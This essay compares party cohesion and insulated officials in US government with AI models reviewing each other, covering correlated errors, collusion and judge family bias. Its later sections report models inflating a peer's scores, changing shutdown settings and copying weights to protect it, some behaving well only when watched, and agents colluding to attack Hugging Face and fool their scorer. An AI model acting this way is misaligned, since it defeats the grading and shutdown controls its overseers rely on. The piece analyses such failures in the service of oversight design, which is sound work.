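Insulated officials are supposed to work the same way whichever party governs. Their oldest protection is the merit system. The Pendleton Act of January 1883 required competitive exams for about a tenth of federal jobs and forbade firing employees in those jobs for refusing to do political work. Republicans had resisted reform for years, but they had just lost the House and feared losing the presidency in 1884. Like the Democrats who accepted the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946, they may have wanted to limit the next president more than their own.

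The best evidence for the merit system concerns competence. The political scientist David Lewis found that, among hundreds of federal programmes graded by George W. Bush's budget office, those under career managers scored higher than those under political appointees. It is harder to show that career officials stop abuses. They can refuse an unlawful order, keep records and warn Congress, but a warning does little if the committee that receives it does not want to investigate.

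The protection has weakened considerably since January 2025. Rapallo cites a count of more than 320,000 federal employees who left in Trump's first year back in office, some by choice and some not. Trump also revived a plan to remove job protection from posts that influence policy, about 50,000 by his administration's estimate. An employee who thinks a dismissal was illegal normally appeals to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Trump fired one of the board's members, and for much of 2025 it had too few to decide cases, which weakened the protection of the employees who rely on it.

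Inspectors general audit agencies from the inside and report to both the agency's head and Congress. Trump fired about seventeen of them in one night in January 2025, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September that the firings were illegal but declined to reinstate anyone, because Trump could give the notice and fire them again. Trump nominated Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, as the Labor Department's new inspector general. A president whose party holds the Senate can usually get such nominees confirmed, so this check depends on how much the majority values neutral candidates.

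Independent commissions were the strongest form of insulation until *Trump v. Slaughter*. The ruling leaves an exception for agencies that exercise "no part of the executive power", as National Law Review quotes it. An office that only investigates and reports might qualify, but one that writes rules or brings cases would not. The GAO is safer because it belongs to Congress and the president cannot fire its head. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress may not give executive powers to an officer it can remove, so the GAO can tell Congress that a president is withholding money illegally but can't release the money itself. Anyone designing a new watchdog would now have to choose between independence and enforcement power.

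Chief Justice John Roberts objects that officials who use the president's power should answer to someone voters can remove. His objection resembles the argument for responsible parties. It is strongest for regulators who make policy but seems weak for auditors, since voters need accurate information to judge the president.

Insulation can make divided government work worse, mainly through vacancies. The National Labor Relations Board had only two of its five members from January 2008 to March 2010, at first because Bush and a Democratic Senate could not agree on nominees. The two decided nearly 600 cases, but the Supreme Court later ruled that they lacked the authority. Letting members stay until their successors arrive would help. Career civil servants pose less of a problem, because they don't need the Senate's approval and keep agencies running while the parties argue.

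### Looser parties, or more of them

In the subpoena example, a House member voted according to her concern for Congress once the party's rewards and punishments became small enough. Primaries are an obvious place to start reducing them, because a small group of committed voters can use a primary to punish her for dissent. In a *top-two* primary, which California and Washington use, candidates of all parties run together and the two with the most votes advance to the general election. A Republican who has angered Republican voters can then survive with votes from Democrats and independents.

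Researchers have found that primary reforms have mixed effects on how legislators vote. Eric McGhee and colleagues reported in 2014 that letting more people vote in a state's primaries did little to make its legislators more moderate. Christian Grose found in 2020 that members of Congress from top-two states were somewhat less extreme than other members. The states that adopted top-two primaries may differ from the rest in other ways, so neither comparison is conclusive.

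Later elections involving Republicans who voted to impeach or convict Trump in 2021 offer a small but more direct test of resistance, which isn't quite the same as moderation. Of the ten House Republicans who voted to impeach him that January, four retired. Three sought re-election in states with ordinary party primaries and lost those primaries, although Democrats could have taken part in each. The other three ran in top-two primaries, and two of them, David Valadao and Dan Newhouse, kept their seats. Senator Lisa Murkowski, who voted to convict him, won again in 2022 after Alaska adopted a similar system that sends four candidates to the general election. She later voted against his tariff emergencies. These are very few cases, but they fit the idea that members resist more when their own party's voters can't remove them alone.

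Districting commissions draw House districts in place of state legislators. They tend to produce a few more competitive seats, but studies have found little effect on how members vote. Since so few districts now split their votes between the parties, a more competitive district will mostly switch parties when the presidency does, and its voters will seldom reward a member for defying the president they chose. Commissions are also easy to override. In November 2025, California's voters set aside their commission's map until after 2030 in response to a Republican map in Texas.

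In *Research*, an account of his own scholarship, Froomkin argues that reformers worry too much about which party a map favours and too little about whether anyone has to compete. If each party packs its voters into safe seats, a map can count as fair by the standard measures even though hardly any member risks losing. He also thinks that state rules on primaries protect the two large parties by encouraging ambitious outsiders to join one of them instead of founding their own.

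Proportional representation would go further, because it would probably bring more parties into Congress. If a state elected five House members from one district, a party with about a fifth of the vote could win a seat. A president whose party held a third of the House would have to bargain with other parties. Congress could allow proportional House elections by repealing a 1967 law that requires single-member districts. The Senate would not change, since each state elects its senators one at a time.

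Illinois provides some American evidence that more proportional elections can loosen parties. Until 1980 it elected three state representatives from each district and let voters give all three of their votes to one candidate, so the weaker party usually won a seat even in its opponents' strongholds. Greg Adams found in 1996 that each party's members in this chamber held a wider range of views than its members in the state senate, which used single-member districts. But proportional systems don't always loosen parties. Where party leaders decide the order of candidates on a closed list, they can move a member who defies them too low to win a seat, so such a system could replace two cohesive parties with several.

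Brazil combines a president with proportional representation, and the president's party often has less than a fifth of the lower house. Congress can check a president, since it impeached Fernando Collor in 1992 and removed Dilma Rousseff in 2016. Presidents build majorities by sharing out ministries and local spending, and a scandal that broke in 2005 revealed that the governing party had also paid members of allied parties for their support. Comparisons by José Antonio Cheibub and others found that presidents without a majority often form working coalitions, much as prime ministers do, although political scientists had earlier expected systems like Brazil's to end in deadlock.

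Deadlock is the main objection to loosening American parties as well. In *The Decline of American Government*, adapted from a 2013 lecture, Pildes warned that reforms meant to give individuals more of a voice can make the whole system less able to function. He wanted stronger party leaders, who can make a compromise under divided government and deliver the votes for it. This is hard to reconcile with the article he wrote with Levinson, because such leaders can also deliver votes for a president of their own party. Compromises also don't always come from leaders. The senators who ended the 2025 shutdown had to break with most of their own caucus.

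## Would AI systems with a common origin behave like members of one party?

Reformers in Washington have to work with whichever officials the voters elect, but a company that has AI systems check each other's work chooses all of them itself. It may well use the same *model* (the trained program behind an AI system) for every job, because training a good model is very expensive and copying it costs almost nothing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers can spread the cost of training over millions of copies.

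Accountants have long insisted that whoever requests a payment must not also approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes how companies now apply this rule to *agents*, AI systems that can run commands or move money without a person directing each step. Microsoft, for example, suggests having one agent prepare a financial transaction and another validate it. But according to an industry analysis quoted in the paper, agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

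In the comparison with government, an AI system's assigned role, such as worker, reviewer or auditor, is like a branch, and its origin is like a party. Origin includes a model's *lineage* (the base model it started from and any models whose weights or outputs its developers used to train it) and its *training recipe* (the data, methods and reward signals that produced it). The worry is that origin predicts a model's behaviour better than its role does, much as Levinson and Pildes think party predicts conflict between Congress and the president. A reviewer would then approve bad work because it came from a related model.

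Common origin, like party cohesion, is a matter of degree. Two copies of a model have identical weights. Developers might also train two models for different jobs from the same base model, or train one model on another's answers. Models from rival companies may have little in common except the public web pages in their training data.

### Four ways a reviewer can fail

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes the kind of mistake a reviewer has to catch. An agent must keep a database's disks from filling up. It finds a nearly full backup drive with a folder called "active", assumes from the name that the folder holds backups still in progress, and decides to delete the contents. The folder actually holds the only copies the company could use to restore its data. The agent has permission to delete files, so the company's usual access controls won't stop it.

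Suppose a second model reviews this plan and approves it. It may have misread the folder's name in the same way, which would be a shared blind spot. It may have recognised the danger but approved the plan anyway because training gave both models the same goal, such as freeing disk space regardless of the harm. It may have judged the plan leniently because the reasoning resembled its own. Or the two models may be coordinating by approving each other's work.

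The company sees the same approval in all four cases. One way to tell them apart is to give the reviewer the same plan from an unrelated model.

| Why the reviewer approves | Does it detect the danger? | Would it approve the plan from an unrelated model? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | No | Yes |
| Shared goal | Yes | Yes, if the plan serves the goal |
| Favouring work like its own | Perhaps, but it is lenient | Less often |
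| Active coordination | Yes | Not unless that model is also taking part |

An AI reviewer that shares a goal with the system it checks resembles a senator who leaves his president's tariffs alone because he likes tariffs. One that favours familiar work resembles the "situational constitutionalists", who object to an order only when the other party's president signs it. Coordination between AI systems resembles the bargains party leaders make when they hand out committee seats. A shared blind spot isn't much like party loyalty, because the reviewer is doing its job as well as it can.

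Hammond and colleagues also separate these problems. They use "collusion" to mean cooperation between agents where people want them to compete, and list correlated failures among similar systems under a different heading.

### How much a shared blind spot costs

*Correlated error* is the tendency of two models to be wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *p* of dangerous plans, and the correlation between their misses is *r*. If *r* is 0, they miss plans independently, and if it is 1, they always miss the same ones. The share that both miss is:

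*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is what chance would produce. The second follows from the definition of correlation as the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, *p*(1 − *p*). The table shows the result when each reviewer misses 10%.

| Correlation *r* | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
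| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A company that assumes the two reviewers' errors are independent would expect the second reviewer to cut missed dangers from 10% to 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second reviewer cuts missed dangers only to 6.4%.

Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) works through a case in which half of a system's answers start out right and each check misses 30% of the wrong ones. If the misses were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five checks would be right. With a correlation of 0.3, 95.3% would be right, and about twenty times as many wrong answers would get through as with independent misses. Ten checks would raise the share of right answers only to about 98%.

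*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) explains that correlation between failures hurts a system that fails only when all its parts fail, but can help when any single failure is enough to ruin a task. In the second case, fewer tasks are ruined if the failures fall on the same ones.

The same reasoning applies to good plans that reviewers reject by mistake. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good plans and either can block a plan, two independent reviewers block 19% of them. If their mistaken rejections have a correlation of 0.6, they block 13.6%. A company that uses related models therefore rejects fewer good plans but misses more dangers. Unified government similarly makes both good and bad bills easier to pass.

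This calculation doesn't depend on loyalty or any other motive, so theories of party government add little to it. A company can estimate *r* by giving its reviewers plans with known faults, and can then choose models that tend to miss different faults.

### What models lack

The House member in the subpoena example stood to lose support if she opposed her own president. A model has no primary to win or career to protect, so its decision has no equivalent of the party term in her calculation unless its developers penalise it for rejecting a related model's work.

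But the House member also gained a little from a stronger Congress, and a model has no similar incentive either. A model that reviews code this morning and writes it this afternoon has no lasting role to defend. That leaves its training and instructions to determine what it does.

The first step in Levinson and Pildes's argument applies to AI systems better than their conclusion does. A role, like a branch of government, has no motives of its own, and calling a model an auditor doesn't by itself give it a reason to find faults.

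An AI reviewer that reliably follows its instructions may not need a motive to do its job, just as a smoke alarm needs none to detect smoke. Motives start to matter if training has given the reviewer some other goal that conflicts with the job.

If copies of a model share a goal, they could be harder to divide than a party. A party has to reward its members for loyalty, but each copy would act on the goal without any reward from the others. Even very cohesive parties include someone like Thomas Massie, whose convictions differ from his colleagues', but copies have the same weights. They differ only in their instructions, what they have read during the task, and the randomness that most systems add when they generate text.

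Copies of the same AI system may still reach different conclusions about a plan if one is given the company's security policy and another its budget, somewhat like senators from different states. It is hard to predict how much their conclusions would differ.

Developers can also retrain or replace a model, while a president can't replace a senator who defies him. This makes a bad reviewer much easier to get rid of than a compliant congressional committee. But a company that trains both the worker and the reviewer fills both offices, a kind of control that Madison tried to prevent. If it trains the reviewer on the worker's answers, the worker has in effect helped to shape its own reviewer.

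It is unclear whether a role given by instructions binds a model more or less tightly than an office binds a person. A model acting as a reviewer may follow its instructions more closely than any official would, because it isn't hoping for promotion, as Klerman suspects some younger judges are. But a model receives its role as text, and other text can interfere with it. He and Yu consider an attacker who hides instructions inside the plan a reviewer has to read. A senator can read a lobbyist's memo without losing track of her role, but models are less reliable at keeping to theirs when they read such text.

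### Designs that borrow separated powers

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a "Madisonian architecture" for AI in *The Digital Gorilla*. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies, and ask how each can check the others. For example, the state can ban a system, and people can refuse to use it. The paper also recommends letting communities veto AI systems in their area and creating oversight bodies with subpoena power.

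The proposal includes little about AI systems checking each other, and the cell for this in its table of checks among the four actors is empty. Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors accept that there are many AI systems with different training, but leave open whether these systems will come to use power in similar ways. They also want open-source, public and private developers to compete, which might make the origins of models more varied.

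*The Digital Gorilla* assumes that each actor tries to keep or enlarge its power, much as Madison assumed the branches would. This assumption is open to the objection Levinson and Pildes made to Madison, because AI as a whole, like Congress, has no will of its own. The assumption therefore has to hold for individual AI systems, but the paper deliberately avoids the question of whether any of them has intentions.

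*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) divides up the work in more detail, in a system for agents that belong to different owners and do business with each other online. The agents write rules as *smart contracts*, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Ordinary software carries out the rules, and people settle disputes. The agents can't change the founding rules or the standards the system uses to evaluate them. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a related design with a legislature, an executive and a judiciary, where contracts restrict each governing agent to the operations its role permits.

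These contracts separate functions but don't specify which model fills each role. In AgentCity, that matters less between the branches than within them, because only the legislature consists mainly of AI models. But for valuable tasks, several agents do the same work and compare results. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that if they all run on one model, the correlation between the agents approaches 1 and the comparison detects much less. They recommend using models from several providers, but their planned experiments don't test this threat directly.

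AgentCity does explain why its parts would resist each other. Owners put down a deposit, and they lose some of it if their agent cheats and gets caught. Cheating doesn't pay as long as:

chance of detection × deposit × share forfeited > gain from cheating

Suppose the owner forfeits half of a $1,000 deposit if cheating is detected, and the chance of detection is 40%. The expected loss from cheating is 0.4 × $500 = $200. If the agents checking the work run on the same model as the cheating agent, and the chance of detection falls to 10%, the expected loss drops to $50. A common origin can therefore weaken both the check and the motive to behave well.

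This motive also belongs to the owner, not the model. An owner who fears losing the deposit can choose a better model or give it stricter instructions, but the penalty has no effect during the task if the owner doesn't know what the agent is doing.

AgentCity also tries to detect agents that vote as a bloc. Each agent ranks every proposal, and the software flags agents whose rankings are unusually similar. Copies of one model might produce nearly identical rankings without coordinating, so this test can't distinguish coordination from common origin. A bloc has much the same effect on the outcome of a vote in either case.

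Ruan and Zhang concede that their system needs "at least one honest branch". If most of the agents and the human judges turn against its purposes, nothing is left to stop them. They also predict that agents will comply better with rules in contracts than with rules in written instructions. That result would help show how reliably a role can constrain a model's behavior, but they published the design before they had results, so the prediction is still a hypothesis.

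The design by He and Yu addresses common origin most directly. A proposed change, such as deleting the backups, goes to a panel of reviewers. The panel must include different model families as well as different roles, such as security auditor, database administrator and cost optimiser. Reviewers in some roles can veto the change. The reviewers can't change anything themselves, and a separate gate carries out the plan only after checking their signed votes.

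Without better evidence, the system assumes that the errors of two reviewers from the same family may be completely correlated, in which case the second reviewer would add nothing under the formula above. In tests of a prototype, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, while a single reviewer approved 18.5%.

Different model families can still be related, because one company may train its model partly on another's outputs. A panel of four brands could therefore be less varied than it looks. Measuring how often the reviewers fail together would be better, and this design also does that when it has past results.

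Apart from their instructions, the panel's reviewers have little reason to resist a proposal. In Madison's terms, the panel's vetoes and gate provide the constitutional means to resist, but not the personal motives. That may be enough to guard against blind spots, but it is less reassuring if two reviewers share a goal that their assigned roles don't override.

### Rewarding a model for breaking ranks

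Competition authorities face a similar problem with cartels, whose members profit from staying loyal to one another. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) suggests adapting the authorities' methods to AI systems, including leniency for the first member to confess. In the European truck cartel, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the arrangement, while the European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion.

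In the AI equivalent, the first agent to report its partners would escape a penalty, and agents that reported later would get smaller reductions. Idowu and colleagues also propose whistleblower agents, which developers would train to expose the others. Both ideas give agents a motive to report other agents, which most of the constitutional designs do not.

But leniency works on cartels because each company cares about its own profits. Two AI copies with the same goal have no separate profits, and one would set back their shared goal by reporting the other. So leniency is better suited to agents that coordinate for individual gain than to agents that want the same thing. A whistleblower from the same lineage as the agents it watches might also share their blind spots, however large its reward.

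Penalties are also weak because an agent's identity is easy to change. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer who changes 1% of a penalised model's parameters and releases it as "Model A.1" with a clean record. A politician's voting record is much harder to shed. The penalty can fall on the developer instead, as AgentCity's falls on the owner, but the developer may not have intended or known about the behaviour.

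### Would different systems collude?

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people can readily prevent collusion among question-answering AI systems, even ones far more capable than humans. If he is right, people could safely use such systems to work on AI safety. He returned to the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he asked what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested system.

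Collusion should be harder to sustain when there are more systems and they differ more in their knowledge, abilities and positions. A group that wants to deceive people needs all its members to stick to the same story, and a single honest answer may expose the deception.

Drexler's argument depends heavily on how independent the systems are. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of giving the group away. Twenty systems that decide independently would keep up the deception only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Twenty copies that always decide alike would keep it up 90% of the time, the same as one system alone. The argument therefore supports using models with different origins, but it gives a company little assurance if it uses the same model in every role.

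The number of systems also matters, since two independent systems in this example would keep up the deception 81% of the time. Some readers who accept Drexler's argument for large, carefully designed groups still expect two very capable systems to collude when nothing in the design prevents it. Such collusion would be a problem for *debate*, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

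Collusion can also happen without an agreement that someone could betray. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating. Copies of a model might collude in a similar way more easily, since each can predict the others' behaviour from its own.

Sceptics also doubt that a defector would necessarily help people. Some possible groups of very capable systems surely contain one that would betray the rest, but its purposes might be no better for humans. The opposite claim, that sufficiently intelligent systems will always find a way to cooperate against people, is also unproven. Both sides are guessing which kinds of groups training is likely to produce.

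Exposing a bad plan also does no good unless someone can verify the report and act on it. If one system calls a plan dangerous and nineteen call it safe, people may side with the nineteen unless they have some way to find out which is right. Susan Collins's public objection to the withheld foreign aid achieved nothing, because Congress didn't act on it.

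## What do tests of related AI models show?

Most of the evidence on how AI reviewers treat related models comes from tests in which one model, the *judge*, grades answers that other models wrote. This task is simpler than reviewing live systems, and the stakes are lower. Many of the models also date from 2024, so the older results describe past models better than the ones companies use now.

### Making the same mistakes

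Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. On a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Stanford's public Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

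They then estimated how much features of a pair add to its rate of matching errors. The last row combines their coefficients for each model's accuracy and for the two accuracies together.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

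Sharing a developer makes two models' errors more alike, but the effect is small compared with how alike different models' errors already are. On Helm, two strong models from rival companies would typically share more of their errors than two average models from the same company. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well applicants' résumés fitted a job, the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

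These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they show how similar the errors are, not how often both models err on the same question. They therefore aren't the *r* in the earlier formula for two reviewers.

Some pairs of models agreed far more often than the averages suggest. When two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because one was built on relatives of the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A company could have put those two models on a panel and believed it was getting two independent opinions.

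Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that high accuracy can't inflate. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common. So they subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

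Suppose two models each answer 80% of ten-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and share a wrong answer on another 0.4%, so they would agree on 64.4%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.644)/(1 − 0.644), or about 0.30. If they agree on 68%, it is 0.10. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.

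Goel and colleagues had nine AI models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. Some of this difference was deserved, because the better models were also more similar to the judges, but the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen judge, from the Chinese company Alibaba, marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

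Shared mistakes could produce this result without any favouritism. A judge without an answer key marks answers wrong when they differ from its own, so it accepts any mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues also found that their judges overrated weaker models because they shared errors with them, sometimes especially with models from the same company. It is hard to tell a blind spot from a preference using questions with a single right answer. Goel and colleagues also caution that they found a correlation, since nobody has a good way to make one model less similar to another without making it worse.

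### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues found a stranger effect of common origin in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, though no list mentioned an animal. Harmful tendencies could pass to a student in a similar way.

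The trait usually failed to pass if the student started from a different base model. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano had little effect on GPT-4.1 mini, although OpenAI made both and sold them under nearly the same name. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same initial weights, so transfer depended on shared starting weights rather than a shared brand.

A little mathematics explains why. Suppose the teacher's training moved its weights from the common starting point by a small amount Δ. On any given input, its output changes by about *J*Δ, where *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A student with the same starting weights has the same *J*. If it takes a small step toward copying the teacher's output, measured by squared error, its own weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between the two movements is:

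Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so copying the teacher on any subject never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer. The guarantee doesn't hold for a student that started from a different point, because its *J* is different.

This matters for a company that makes its worker and its reviewer from one base model and trains the reviewer on the worker's output. If the worker has picked up a bad goal, the reviewer might acquire it from data that looks harmless, and filtering that data wouldn't help because there is nothing in it to find. But the experiment differs from that situation. Real training mixes data from many sources, a favourite animal is barely a goal, and Cloud and colleagues didn't ask the student to review the teacher's work.

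A model may also learn less from training on the answers of a closely related model. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks and found that a stronger model gained more from training on a weaker one's answers when the two made different errors.

### Preferring the family's answers

By 2024 several groups had reported that AI judges rate their own answers above those of other models. Switching to a different judge doesn't help if the new judge favours models related to it. It is also hard to tell bias from good judgement. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge may score its own answers higher because they are better.

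Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, dealt with much of this problem by having different judges compare the same answers. They used two sizes of model from each of four families, where a family is the set of models a developer releases under one name. For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared the answers of every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own answers. The table shows how often each family's answers won, with a tie counting as half a win.

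| Family of the answer | Same-family judge | Average of the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

A simpler comparison, between each judge's support for its own family's answers and its support for other families' answers, gives very different results because it mostly reflects answer quality. All the judges favored Qwen's answers and disfavored Yi's. The Qwen judge supported Qwen answers 16 points more than it supported other families' answers, while the Yi judge showed no such gap. The family effect also remained when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for human readers' verdicts, though those readers agreed with each other on only two-thirds of the items.

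Much of the family effect seems to come from familiarity. Each word or word fragment in a related model's answer was about twice as predictable to the judges as one in an unrelated model's answer, and adjusting for this removed 61% of the effect. Such judges would presumably also favour an unrelated model that happened to write like a related one. Answer order was a bigger problem for the panel than family, since swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55% of comparisons.

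Across all four families, an answer's support rose from about 48% to 55% when the judge came from the same family. Party has a much larger effect in Congress. When the House voted on the Canada tariffs in February 2026, about 97% of the Republicans who voted sided with Trump, and fewer than 1% of the Democrats did. If models from one family are a party, they are a loose one, more like the Democrats of 1937 than either party today.

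Other tests mostly point the same way but disagree about which families show the bias:

- *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones.
- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges raised their relatives' win rates by 3.8% and 2.6%, while the Qwen judge lowered its relatives' by 2.8%.
- Among judges of images and text, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a preference in nine of 12 pairings of Qwen-based models.
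- With answers to medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges did.

The medical figure is the largest, but one of the two answers was often the judge's own, so the figure combines bias toward related models with self-preference.

### What a group label does

People in politics know who belongs to their party, but a model may have no way to identify where a text came from unless someone labels it. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested the effect of the label. They asked 12 open models questions with one right answer, after showing each model seven supposed peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The table gives the share of trials in which a model switched from its own answer to the wrong one.

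| Label on the seven peers | Adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| Same model family | 16.4% |
| GPT models | 6.9% |
| Same arbitrary colour group | 16.4% |
| Other colour group | 4.2% |

A meaningless colour had at least as much effect as a family name. The increase for the same family wasn't statistically significant across all 12 models, but it was when one unusually suggestible small model was excluded. The peers' answers were scripted, so real kinship couldn't have affected the results.

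A single outside dissenter did not help the models resist a wrong consensus. When one peer from the other group gave the correct answer against a wrong majority from the model's own group, the model followed the majority 21.4% of the time, averaged over the types of label, up from 16.7% with no dissenter. In the classic human experiments, by contrast, a lone dissenter made people much less likely to conform. Telling the models to reason step by step cut conformity roughly in half and made most of the differences between groups statistically insignificant.

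*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found a similar effect of labels in 18 OpenAI and Claude models. Its agents played ten rounds of a game in which they shared out points. A bare group label had a large effect only when agents gave up nothing by being generous, and the effect shrank sharply once they could keep the points. Agents favoured their group mainly after they had watched its members favour each other, and an individual's own record could override the group's. Because the groups were arbitrary, this favouritism is more like a legislature's informal norms than like favouritism based on common ancestry.

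A company can easily strip the labels from a plan before sending it to a reviewer, which should remove this part of the problem. It won't remove the whole problem, since the medical judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* weren't told who wrote the answers they ranked.

### Shielding another model from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* examines a closer parallel to an official protecting an ally than a judge adding a few points to a familiar answer. It covers eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. In one scenario, a model knew that operators would shut down another AI agent if the agent's work scored below a threshold. The model had to score that work, which was bad enough to fail.

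All eight models sometimes protected the other agent, though nobody had asked them to. They inflated its scores, changed the settings that controlled the shutdown, or copied its weights somewhere safe. Fortune (2026) reported that some behaved properly only when they thought people were monitoring them. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the models learned of their relationship with the other agent from documents they came across during the task.

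Models protected a peer more often when it had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99% in some conditions, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. The study mainly compared cooperative peers with uncooperative ones, not related models with unrelated ones, so it can't show whether models protect their own family more.

In a second article, Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as guessing that the cause was either a general reluctance to harm other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". Later work supports the first explanation. Other researchers repeated the experiment with five of the models and found the same general pattern, although some rates differed a good deal. When they replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose his job, the four models they tested protected him about as much as the AI.

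That is some reassurance about solidarity but little for anyone who needs an honest grade, because a reviewer that passes bad work out of sympathy for everybody is still unreliable. Claude models in particular sometimes openly refused to take part in a shutdown. This is less of a problem than a false score, because the operator can see the refusal and assign the job to someone else.

### The Hugging Face incident

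In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated a multi-day attack on Hugging Face through an unauthorised message board. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff wrote the report with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

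About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. The attack was part of the agents' effort to fool the automated scorer that graded them. Some described giving up their own chances of success to benefit "the swarm".

At least one agent objected. It concluded that another agent's activity on Hugging Face was malicious and stayed out. Another agent wrote that "We should obey collective", stalled for a while, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task. It seems to have been reluctant to sacrifice its task, not to join the attack. About 500 agents on the board never joined. Some may have disapproved, but others may have been busy or finished, so they can't all be counted as objectors.

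This is the best-documented case of AI agents from one developer acting together outside a laboratory experiment, but it is weak evidence about whether related models check each other. OpenAI hadn't asked any of these agents to watch the others, so they were more like a president's campaign staff than a Congress overseeing the president. Their cooperation also may not have been a form of party discipline. They all had the same kind of task and the same scorer, so cooperation helped them whatever their lineage, and there were no agents from another company to compare them with.

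The investigation is more relevant, because in it a related model had a checking role. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes how the investigators, who had too much material to read by hand, relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They found it unreliable at this kind of work. They didn't notice it lying but were "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". A second analysis of the same records by another company's model would have given them something to compare with it.

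### Does a different developer provide real opposition?

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured each model's similarity only to models from other developers in its group. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, even after the adjustment for chance. Kim and colleagues found the same trend in their leaderboards. Models have improved greatly since then, so if the trend has continued, the strongest systems of 2026 make more similar mistakes than these figures suggest.

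Kim and colleagues also simulated how this overlap could affect a job market. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random to rank applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms' rankings had been independent, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interviews. About 20% received none. Some of these applicants were a poor fit, so part of the agreement was legitimate. But an applicant whom the models wrongly rank low would have little chance of finding a firm that ranks them higher.

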